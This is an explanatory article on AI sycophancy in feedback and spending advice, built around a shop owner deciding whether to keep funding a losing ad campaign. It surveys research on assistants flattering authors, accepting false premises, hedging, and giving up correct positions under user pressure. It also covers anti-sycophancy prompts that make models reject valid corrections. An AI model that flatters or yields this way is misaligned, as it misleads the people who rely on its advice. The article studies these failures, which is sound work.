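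Naveed and Fain also measured how firmly each version held to correct answers on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. Final accuracy was 81.9% with the objective prompt, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic prompt. Yet the strongly sycophantic version was no more generous in its feedback than the ordinary one, so firmness on facts and candour about a person's work are evidently different traits.

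### What users thought of the objective version

Naveed and Fain then tested the four versions with people. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective version scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Its respect and satisfaction ratings were significantly lower than those of all three other versions, but its trust rating was significantly lower only than the ordinary version's.

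In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after getting feedback. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, and users of the ordinary version added about 9. A model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Quality rose by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.29 with the ordinary one. Final quality did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

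There is only weak evidence that people dislike candour and gain nothing from it. The low ratings came from conversations about public policy, where nobody was asking for an opinion of their own work. The objective prompt also demanded directness and brevity, so people may have disliked the manner of the replies rather than the disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the two. Almost two-thirds of the people who wrote the emails rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones leaves little room for a serious mistake. Candid feedback has more to offer on a plan with a 40-sale gap in its forecast.

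### Plans that rest on a false premise

Suppose the owner writes, "My ads cost too much per sale because the photographs are dull. How can I improve them?" In fact the photographs are fine, and customers are giving up at a confusing checkout page. The assistant offers eight sensible suggestions about lighting and backgrounds. Every suggestion might be correct, and none flatters the owner, but the owner is about to pay for new photographs that won't fix the checkout page.

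The paired test can't detect whether the assistant has accepted the false premise, because both versions of the request contain it. If the assistant accepts it in both replies, they will look equally positive.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models accept a user's framing without probing it. A judge model reads each question and answer, and scores the answer 1 if it accepts the framing and 0 if it challenges it. The researchers score answers written by people in the same way, and subtract the human average from the model's. Across about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, 11 models accepted the framing 88% of the time and people 60%, a difference of 28 percentage points.

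The subtraction matters because accepting a premise is usually right. Most people who ask how to take better photographs, for example, do need better photographs. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used 3,777 statements from an advice forum that contained doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me." The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. These statements had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark uses 50% as its reference point, a fairly arbitrary choice.

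These models are now old (the newest was GPT-5), but the problem persists. When Naveed and Fain ran three of ELEPHANT's datasets on GPT-5.4-mini, it accepted the user's framing in 50.5% of its replies. The objective prompt reduced this to 20.3%. The mix of questions differed, so the 50.5% is not directly comparable with the 88%.

All these figures are uncertain because framing is hard to score. Cheng and colleagues checked their judge model against three human experts and found at least 83% agreement. But *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to relationship advice, and its human scorers found much less acceptance of framing than one judge model did, with gaps of up to 50 points. Comparisons between two prompts scored by the same judge are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

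The physics-marking study shows the same weakness more clearly. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models a deliberately wrong solution and asked them to mark answers written by older language models against it. The models' combined marks were off by an average of 8% of the marks available when they had the correct solution, and by 32% when they had the wrong one. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers considered fully correct. An owner who tells an assistant that "$90 a sale is normal in this industry" may similarly be giving it a wrong benchmark, and the assistant may then judge $67 a sale to be a success.

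### Faults that don't affect the verdict

Researchers have studied softened criticism less than flattery. The closest measure is ELEPHANT's indirectness score, which records whether an answer hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance. On ordinary requests for advice, models did this 84% of the time, compared with 21% for people. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini did it in 81% of replies, and still in 54% with the objective prompt.

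When nobody can tell whether the next $4,000 will bring 60 sales or 100, a vague answer is better than a confident instruction. But an owner who reads "you may want to revisit some of your assumptions" can't tell whether the assistant is uncertain about the forecast or being polite about its flaws.

Long lists of faults can also hide the important one. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) matched the criticisms in model-written reviews of research papers to the parts of the paper they concerned. Unlike earlier models, the latest ones drew most of their criticism from the appendix. The analysis did not test whether the criticisms were correct, and an appendix can contain a fatal error. Still, a review that lists a dozen faults in the appendix may look rigorous without addressing the paper's main claim. Feedback on an advertising campaign could similarly fill a page with comments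 on fonts and posting times and miss the main problem.

Generic comments have a similar effect. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared expert reviews of journal articles from a British university department with reviews written by models from 2024 and early 2025. The experts' reviews tended to be more specific and to draw on knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's were more standardised and repetitive and included unrequested suggestions for improvement. Advice such as "strengthen the literature review" for an article or "clarify the target audience" for a campaign could apply to almost any work of its kind.

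A direct test of softening would give a separate assessor only the faults from an assistant's review, without the praise or cushioning, and ask for a verdict. If the assessor says "don't launch" and the assistant said "launch", the softening probably made the difference. More simply, the owner can ask the assistant which fault matters most and how many sales to expect if that fault is real. An estimate of 60 sales rather than 100 would make it clear that the fault is serious.

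### Leaving the author out

Users can reduce feedback sycophancy by not saying that they wrote the work. The paired test already measures how well this works, because the plain request in step 2 doesn't mention authorship. In Naveed and Fain's results, adding "I wrote" made feedback more positive in 79.5% of untied comparisons. Adding "I did not write" did so in 45.6%, close to the neutral 50%, so denying authorship adds little and the owner has no need to lie.

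Authorship labels can strongly affect a model's judgement when quality is a matter of taste. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) gave 556 people and 13 models pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people.

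The labels there were "human" and "AI" rather than "mine" and "somebody else's", so the numbers don't apply directly to the shop owner. They do suggest that hiding authorship matters more with a model than with a human reader. The AI label counted heavily against a passage, so assistants don't always favour machine-written work. If the assistant helped to write the owner's plan, however, it may rate the plan too kindly, as a model did with its own earlier output in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), where it gave model-written feedback higher scores than human raters did.

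### Neutral questions and third parties

People often advise phrasing a request as a neutral question. Choi and colleagues tested part of this advice on GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using 300 problems about romantic relationships, each written as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command. Grammatical form alone made no systematic difference. It mattered more whether the wording presupposed that the user was right.

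A question can still reveal the answer the user wants. "Isn't it too early to give up on this campaign?" tells the assistant that the owner hopes to continue. The owner could avoid this by asking, "Here are the figures for a campaign. How many sales would you expect from another $4,000?" The result comes from relationship advice, which is very different from advertising, and the scoring of framing was not very reliable, but the result is plausible.

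Another common suggestion is to attribute the work or the opinion to someone else. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that opinions stated in the first person lead to more sycophancy than those in the third person. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found much the same in four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

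But they followed it far more often still when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a reference work. "A friend thinks this will bring 100 sales" may therefore influence the assistant less than "I think this will bring 100 sales", while "our agency, which is usually right, forecasts 100" may influence it much more. Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting requests in the third person, among other remedies, and describe the results as mixed. Leaving the forecast out still looks safer.

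In some trials, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models followed the user's false belief about as often as before. This suggests that on factual questions they give the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, rather than trying to please the reader. If that is right, an owner who adds "be honest, I won't be offended" but leaves "I think it will bring 100" in the request has not removed the cause of the bias.

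### Ranking against alternatives

Ranking plans removes the effect of general leniency, because adding the same bonus to every plan doesn't change their order. Hiding authorship can't do this. If the owner's plan deserves 55 and two rival plans deserve 60 and 50, an assistant that adds 20 points to each gives them 75, 80 and 70, and the best plan still comes first. But if it adds 10 points only to the owner's plan, the marks are 65, 60 and 50, and the owner's plan wrongly comes first. Ranking therefore works only if the assistant doesn't know which plan is the owner's.

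Researchers who use models to score academic work now largely agree that rankings are more informative than raw scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) uses rank order instead of the usual measures of accuracy because models tend to give higher scores than experts do. Langfeldt and colleagues note that a single predicted score means little until it is converted to a position in a set, such as the top 10%.

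The best evidence from business comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), in which models and people ranked a set of new ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the eventual results, and models in the GPT-5 family were between 0.67 and 0.71. Three investors with MBAs ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The set was small enough that anything below about 0.31 could have been chance, but a model that could only flatter would not have done as well as these models did.

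None of the ventures belonged to the person asking, though, so the result shows what models can do when flattery is not a factor. Models can also rank work well without reading it closely. In the study by Langfeldt and colleagues, the models' scores agreed moderately with the department's ratings whether the models were given the full article or only the title and abstract, so they were apparently guessing from general signs of quality. Such guesses can be useful across 50 articles but miss the one assumption that makes a particular plan fail.

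A ranking also can't show whether the winner is worth the money, because the best of three bad plans still ranks first. The owner can avoid this problem by including "keep the $4,000 in the bank" among the options.

### Asking for reasons to reject

The remaining remedy is to tell the assistant to be critical or to argue against the plan. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt, a mild version of this, reduced sycophancy on almost every measure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two shorter prompts on two small open models. One was a gentle request not to be overly agreeable, and the other was an instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and say clearly when the user was wrong.

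| Model and measure | No prompt | Gentle prompt | Firm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, positive feedback | 49% | 25% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accepts framing in advice | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, positive feedback | 42% | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, accepts framing in advice | 97% | 99% | 98% |

The prompts made both models less positive about people's work but barely more likely to question a premise, even though the firm prompt explicitly asked them to identify flawed assumptions. GPT-5.4-mini did much better on framing with its objective prompt, so this may be a limitation of small, older models.

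The prompts also worked much better when users only stated a wish than when they gave a reason. When a user only said they wanted a particular wrong answer, Llama gave that answer 58% of the time, and the gentle prompt cut this to 4%. When the user offered a reason for the wrong answer, Llama gave it 90% of the time without a prompt and 79% with the gentle one. Owners usually have reasons, and "It needs more time because the algorithm is still learning" is likely to sway an assistant more than "please tell me it's working".

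In *DealsFlow*, one model rates a pitch deck, then a second acts as a sceptic that can lower a score but never raise it. On the fund's mature investments, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the eventual returns, compared with 0.38 for a model without such constraints. The gain is modest, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.45 runs from 0.32 to 0.57. The sceptic's own contribution is unclear because the system also includes caps on unsupported claims.

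An assistant told to criticise may also find faults that aren't there. In the physics study, when the models marked without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers gave zero. When the models had the correct solution and an instruction to be strict, that number fell to 2, but the number of answers that all five gave zero and human markers gave full marks rose from 9 to 12. Some of these errors were petty, such as rejecting 9.361 yards because the textbook answer was 9.4.

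Other tests have found similar costs:

- In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy moved about 21% of correct answers to "uncertain" in DeepSeek and Doubao when their reasoning mode was off. The shift was smaller with reasoning on.
- *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27–47% of corrections that were valid.
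- *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several methods for making models resist unsupported pressure also made them less willing to respond to real evidence.

The same trade-off appears in current models. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. If the owner explains that a technical fault left two weeks of sales out of the figures, an assistant that dismisses the explanation could be as costly as one that agrees too readily.

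These studies count wrong marks, needless uncertainty and refused corrections. They don't count invented faults in business plans, so the rate at which a harsh prompt would produce them is unknown. The owner can make such faults easier to spot by asking the assistant to tie each objection to a particular line or figure in the plan and to say what evidence would remove it. For example, the owner can check "The plan assumes $40 a sale, but the last 90 sales cost $67 each" in a minute, while "The market may be saturated" could appear in a review of any plan.

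## How approval becomes advice to keep spending

An assistant that rates a plan too generously may still advise against spending more on it. It might give the shop owner's plan 75 instead of 55, yet recommend keeping the remaining $4,000 because each sale is costing $67. Researchers have studied how assistants rate plans much more than whether they advise people to keep spending. In most tests of spending decisions, language models cut losses more readily than people do, with some striking exceptions.

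### A model in Staw's experiment

In 2025, Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released that April. They began with Barry Staw's case of the company with two divisions and had the model act as the executive. In the second round, the model had $20 million to divide. It gave the division it had originally chosen an average of $4.65 million after losses and $14.41 million after gains, whereas Staw's students tended to give more after losses.

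Personal responsibility didn't produce escalation either. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the failing division received $5.18 million, slightly more than when the model had made that choice itself in a scenario that put its job at risk. But the case has no right answer, and a model that just moved money to the division that had done better lately would produce similar figures. Moving money this way would hurt an owner whose product sells mainly in December, although it would help one with a hopeless campaign.

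The next experiment is closer to the shop owner's situation. The model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the new money to the other one. Each combination had 500 trials.

| Result of the first investment | Vice-president's proposal | Support from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Reinvest | 0% |
| Losses | Move the money | 12.6% |
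| Gains | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Gains | Move the money | 85.8% |

An assistant that approved whatever its user proposed could not have produced the zero in the first row. But the model had some help, because after losses the prompt added that senior management was watching closely and worried about the earlier results.

The other rows are hard to explain. If the model opposed reinvesting after losses, it should have supported moving the money more than 12.6% of the time. It may have favored splitting the money, as it did when it made the investment itself, but that doesn't explain why it would favor abandoning a division that was doing well.

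The table's labels may be wrong. Barkett and colleagues add up all four rows and report that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of cases, although the vice-president proposed the opposite in half of the trials. The last column may instead record how often the model favoured the original division, whatever the vice-president wanted. Three rows would then make sense, since the model would be abandoning losers and defending a winner, and only the 5.6% would remain strange. The zero is the safest number in the table to rely on because it means much the same on either reading.

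### Two peers and a desperate executive

Barkett and colleagues then had two AI agents exchange three rounds of messages about a division that was losing money. The pair escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one agent had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two decided jointly as peers.

If this is right, asking a second assistant to discuss the decision with the first could make matters much worse. However, the paper's reporting of this experiment has faults. A column that should show the average share of money given to one division instead repeats the escalation rates, which don't fit the overall average of 48.7% printed beneath them. The paper also gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected per group if the arrangement made no difference, but its own percentages imply about 182, and 68 is roughly the expected number of trials *without*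 escalation. The groups probably differ a lot, but someone should recheck the coding before anyone relies on the direction of the difference.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-declining division for over two decades. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave the division at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

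Without a comparison group with a calmer executive, nobody can tell which of these pressures mattered. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the character's reputation and legacy. Someone whose options depend on a division may have selfish reasons to keep funding it, so the model may simply have played the part well. The 2,000 trials are also less informative than they seem, because the published quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%.

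Still, a role can change what a model recommends. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a benchmark about moving money between business units, makes use of this by giving its simulated advisers different roles. The finance chief's prompt lists "excessive conservatism" as a risk of the role, while another adviser's prompt lists a growth-at-all-costs mentality. A shop owner who opens with "You are my growth marketer and you believe in this brand" may also be deciding what the model will recommend.

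### Other models, and what the tests leave out

Barkett and colleagues used hypothetical money and tested only one model, which is now old. No one appears to have repeated the peer or persona experiments on a leading 2026 model, but several newer studies have tested the simpler sunk-cost effect.

Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, under 12 conditions in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Bose varied whether the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment, whether the scenario was familiar or invented, and whether the model was assigned an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Mentioning earlier investment changed how often the model chose to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points in any condition, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

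A more sensitive measure, the probability a model assigns to investing, did show an effect of past spending. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Arkes and Blumer's plane question and a variant of it to Jev, a model that returns choices with probabilities instead of text. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest. But when the company had already spent money, the probability Jev assigned to investing rose from 1% to 6–7% on the original question and from 0% to about 9% on the variant.

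Imperatrice and colleagues did not test a closer decision, where the effect could be small or large. If the probability of investing again rose by only six points, the effect would hardly matter. But on the original question, those six points meant that the odds of investing rose at least sixfold. If the odds rose by the same multiple for a project that Jev would otherwise back with a probability of 30%, the probability would rise above 70% and the answer would change.

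Other studies have had different results. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and a 2026 study in which the effect varied in strength and even direction between models. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

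The clean results also come from questions that largely state the forecast. Bose's prompts state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. In the plane question, a rival already sells a better and cheaper plane. A model then only has to ignore an irrelevant sentence about past spending. The shop owner needs to know whether the next $4,000 will bring 60 sales or 100, and none of these tests includes a question that uncertain.

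### Where the owner's hopes get in

An adviser given clear figures usually recommends against spending more on a losing effort. This suggests that bias is more likely to enter through the figures the owner chooses to supply, through attachment to an earlier position, or through the argument that follows an unwelcome answer. This is an inference, because no experiment has followed real campaigns from a hopeful description through the advice to the final loss.

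The owner can mislead an adviser without saying anything false. Suppose the owner leaves out the full record (90 sales for $6,000) and writes only that the best recent stretch brought 22 sales for $1,000. At that rate another $4,000 would bring 88 sales and $4,400 of margin, so the adviser recommends continuing, without flattering the owner or making an arithmetic error. But even if the campaign's true sales rate never changed, the best of its six $1,000 stretches would bring at least 22 sales about one time in five by chance.

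If the adviser sees the full record and advises stopping, the owner may argue. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and adapted its pressure to the replies. The share of conversations in which a model behaved sycophantically ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the scoring model cited, 94% came after the first reply. The most common failure, found in a third of conversations on average, was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, was upset or claimed authority, without offering new evidence.

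These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that a DeepSeek model had already failed. About a third of the failures were serious enough to change what the reply told the user to do or believe, and removing one clause would have fixed the rest. Even so, tests that record only an assistant's first answer, as most of the sunk-cost experiments above do, will miss most of this behaviour.

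A system prompt that put accuracy first cut this kind of yielding from 33% to 5% of conversations. It also made all eight models more likely to ignore or misstate the user's feelings, although a more balanced prompt prevented most of that increase in the four models tested with it. No model in any run failed the benchmark's rule about updating on real evidence. This is encouraging because instructions against sycophancy also made models reject valid corrections in some of the earlier tests.

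### Stubborn and easily swayed

An assistant can also favor its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. The models then answered again after seeing an answer from another, fictitious model and that model's stated accuracy. The researchers could show a model its first answer or hide it. Hiding it would be impossible with people, who remember what they said.

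Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Given advice that contradicted its answer, it switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. The tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to a different model.

Yet the model also gave contradiction too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to about 63%:

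0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. When the answer was visible, its confidence moved about twice as far as it should have, but seeing the answer also added roughly 21 points, so Gemma would end at 67% and keep its original answer. Supporting advice had close to the right effect.

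Questions about latitudes differ greatly from advertising decisions, and these models are old. If the pattern carries over, though, both errors would favor continued spending when the owner wants to continue. An earlier recommendation to continue, still visible in the chat, would make the adviser slow to react to worse figures. If the adviser recommended stopping and the owner objected, it would give the objection too much weight. The owner could start a new chat for each review, or describe the earlier recommendation as someone else's.

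Attachment may be greater when the model is in charge. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that agents favoured their own past choices more when they perceived they were in control, although some agents still did better than people at similar tasks.

Asking an AI adviser how sure it is reveals less than one might expect about whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know." The ratings predicted that later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. On one of the scales, the four models without step-by-step reasoning gave a correct answer a higher verbal rating than a wrong one only about 53–65% of the time, when guessing would give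 50%. Reasoning models showed the same general pattern. If an adviser says it is "90% sure" the campaign will recover, the figure may mainly reflect its commitment to its recommendation.

### A taste for the long term

A model may also lean towards continuing before the owner has expressed any hope. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had seven leading models choose between pairs of business strategies, 50 times each. The models almost always preferred long-term to short-term performance, and they preferred offering something distinctive to competing on price. Romasanta and colleagues use "trendslop" to mean fashionable advice that takes little account of the company receiving it.

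They then ran over 15,000 trials with GPT-5, varying the type of company, from start-ups to banks and hospitals, and the amount of detail. Adding context changed the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average, and sometimes increased it. Reversing the order of the two options lowered the share by 19%, a larger effect, which suggests the model was not reasoning carefully about strategy.

This might favour more spending, because "build the brand" sounds long-term and "pause the advertisements" sounds short-term, even when the money saved would pay for something better next year. But the study had no question about stopping a losing project, and many of its choices have no right answer without detailed figures. A preference for the long term is an error only where the facts favour the short term, and the article doesn't report a test with enough figures to settle which option was better.

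A better adviser would say what the long-term benefit is and compare it with the cost. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of how reporting relationships affect models' advice, separately scores whether a model mentions long-term value, whether it uses that value to argue against cutting or deferring, and whether it compares what would happen under each choice. An owner can look for the same comparison in an adviser's answer. "Continuing should bring 20 repeat orders by June, worth $1,000" gives the owner a figure to check and compare with the cost of continuing, which "stopping now would waste the awareness you've built" does not.

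When GPT-5 did not have to choose one strategy, it often recommended both. For the shop owner, that would mean cutting the budget to $2,000 and trying some new advertisements. At 60 sales per $4,000, this halves the loss from $1,000 to $500, but the advice is still to spend money at a loss unless the $2,000 buys useful information.

### What a "continue" is worth

Suppose an owner is deciding how much an adviser's recommendation to spend another $4,000 on a campaign should change their mind. The campaign is sound if the money would bring 100 sales, for a gain of $1,000, and failing if it would bring 60, for a loss of $1,000. If the owner starts with a 40% chance that the campaign is sound, spending the money has an expected loss of $200, so the owner should stop unless the adviser provides good evidence that it is sound.

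The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the recommendation is if the campaign is sound than if it is failing. Bayes' rule then gives:

new odds of soundness = old odds × likelihood ratio

A flattering adviser might recommend continuing 95% of sound campaigns and 70% of failing ones. Its recommendation to continue then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. This raises the owner's odds that the campaign is sound from 0.67 to 0.90, a probability of 47.5%. The owner needs more than 50% to break even, so the right decision is still to stop.

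A "stop" from the same adviser is much more informative. The adviser gives it to 5% of sound campaigns and 30% of failing ones, so it lowers the chance that a campaign is sound from 40% to 10%.

The table compares this adviser with a more discerning one. In the last row, the owner objects to every "stop", and the discerning adviser gives in a third of the time, whether or not its advice was right. All the rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real assistant on real campaigns.

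| Adviser | Says "continue" if sound | Says "continue" if failing | Chance of soundness after "continue" | Chance after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 70% | 47.5% | 10% |
| Discerning | 90% | 20% | 75% | 8% |
| Discerning, but gives way | 93% | 47% | 57% | 8% |

An owner who would otherwise stop gains $240 on average by following the discerning adviser. If that adviser gives way to a third of objections, the average gain falls to about $93. Following the flattering adviser loses the owner $40 on average, even though it correctly recommends continuing with nearly every sound campaign.

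Arguing with the adviser makes only "continue" less informative. A "stop" that the adviser maintains is as informative as it was before the argument, because in this example the adviser abandons right and wrong verdicts equally often. The owner should therefore give little weight to a "continue" that came only after three objections, but a good deal to a "stop" that the adviser maintained through all three.

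The flattering adviser can still be useful. If the owner had started out 60% confident that the campaign was sound, they would have continued by default, and the adviser's occasional "stop" would have lowered that confidence to 20% and saved money. An adviser that rarely objects is most useful to someone who was going to continue anyway but takes the rare objection seriously.

Asking the same assistant five times provides much less evidence than five independent replies would, because the replies come from one model reading one account and mostly share the same mistakes. If they were independent, five "continues" from the flattering adviser would raise the chance that the campaign is sound from 40% to about 75%. Even an honest adviser can't tell sound campaigns from failing ones if owners describe both in the same hopeful terms and leave out the same bad weeks. The likelihood ratio is then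 1, so the adviser's recommendation provides no evidence either way.

### When it makes sense to persist

An adviser can also make people stop too soon. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), language models ran simulated firms through fifty years of technological change. In all 24 periods used for this comparison, the firms were better at seeing where technology was going than at investing in it. Often a research memo contained the right idea, but the board dropped it because it didn't fit the current business. One board kept a research project on ranking search results by users' clicks in 1996, then cancelled it in 1998.

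Continuing for a while can be worthwhile even when committing the whole budget isn't, because the owner can stop after learning more. Economists call this option value. With the same 40% chance that the campaign is sound, the owner could spend $1,000 first, then spend the other $3,000 only if at least 20 sales arrive. A sound campaign should bring about 25 sales from the first $1,000, and a failing one about 15.

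If the test always gave the right answer, this plan would be worth $250 on average:

0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $250 = $250

Sales vary by chance, so the test would lead the owner to stop a sound campaign about 13% of the time and continue a failing one about 12% of the time. These errors reduce the average gain to roughly $150, which is still better than stopping at once ($0) or committing all $4,000 (−$200). An adviser can therefore recommend such a test without being soft on the owner. But the gain depends on the owner actually stopping at 19 sales, and advice like "let's give it a bit longer" doesn't say when to stop.

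New products may need a period of losses for the same reason. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a simulated company that AI agents run. In one run, the researchers told the agents in charge of the company, its advertising and its finances to accept early losses on advertising in order to understand customers and win later sales without advertising. The agents were more willing to sacrifice immediate profit than in a second run without the instruction. With one run of each kind, this is only an illustration, but it shows how easily an owner could get an agent to tolerate losses, whether or not the campaign justified them.

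McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people who seem to honour sunk costs may be responding sensibly to information, reputation or limited resources. Past spending can show that a project is nearer completion, and a company that readily abandons projects may struggle to find partners for the next one. These arguments fit the economists' rule because they concern future benefits. They apply better to a half-built factory than to the shop's advertisements, because customers won't miss the advertisements.

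In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick points out that a tendency to honour sunk costs can help people keep their resolutions. Someone who expects to feel too lazy for the theatre on a winter evening can buy tickets in advance, knowing that they will hate to waste them. Paying for a month of advertising in advance could likewise help a shop owner who tends to abandon every campaign after one bad week, but it would harm an owner who tends to keep failing campaigns running.

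Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), argues that people can reasonably care whether past sacrifices turn out to have been in vain, and that later actions can sometimes redeem them. His argument is more persuasive for lives lost in a war or years spent on a book than for $6,000 of advertising. If the owner cares about finishing what they started, an adviser has no grounds for calling that a mistake in arithmetic. It can still tell them that continuing has an expected cost of $200 if the campaign has a 40% chance of being sound.

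## Advertising campaigns: what the figures can and cannot tell an adviser

The examples so far have assumed that advertising caused the shop's 90 sales. A number like that usually comes from the company that sold the advertising, and it measures something slightly different from the sales the advertising caused.

### From impression to sale

An advertising platform such as Google or Meta records an impression each time it shows someone an advertisement, and a click when the person follows it. The advertiser's website then records what the visitor does. A shop counts sales, while a business with a slower sales process may count leads (people who sign up or enquire) and learn weeks later which of them buy. The shop's $6,000 might have paid for 600,000 impressions, which led to 6,000 clicks ($1 each) and 90 sales.

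The platform uses an attribution rule to decide which sales to credit to an advertisement. One common rule gives all the credit to the last advertisement the buyer clicked, if the purchase follows within a set time.

The owner instead needs to know the incremental effect, which is the sales that would not have happened without the advertising. Attributed sales can include purchases by people who had already decided to buy, searched for the shop's name and clicked the advertisement at the top of the page. Attribution can also miss sales, for example when someone sees an advertisement on a phone and buys later on a laptop.

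Suppose 30 of the shop's 90 buyers would have come anyway. The advertising then brought 60 sales at a cost of $100 each, and at that rate the next $4,000 would lose $2,000, not the $1,000 implied by the dashboard. If instead the advertising brought all 90 sales and another 30 that the platform missed, each sale cost $50 and the next $4,000 would break even at that rate. The dashboard shows a cost of $67 a sale in both cases, so an adviser that sees only the dashboard can't tell which case applies.

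### What happened when eBay stopped advertising

The best-known measurement of this gap comes from eBay. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when the company switched off some of its search advertising.

In March 2012, eBay stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft for advertisements on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", but kept paying Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6%, but most of that was seasonal. Once the researchers allowed for the trend on the other search engines, the fall was about 0.5%. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the advertisement clicked the free search result instead.

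The larger experiment covered searches that did not mention eBay, such as "cell phone". The company stopped these advertisements for 60 days in 68 of the 210 media markets in the United States. eBay attributed a sale to advertising if the user bought within 24 hours of clicking a paid Google link. These attributed sales fell by more than 72% in the 68 markets, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the advertisements added 0.66% to sales, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

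They also calculated the return on investment (ROI), the gain as a percentage of the cost, in three ways.

| Method | Estimated ROI |
|---|---|
| Relate spending to revenue across markets and days | 4,173% |
| The same, allowing for differences between markets and dates | 1,632% |
| Use the experiment | −63% |

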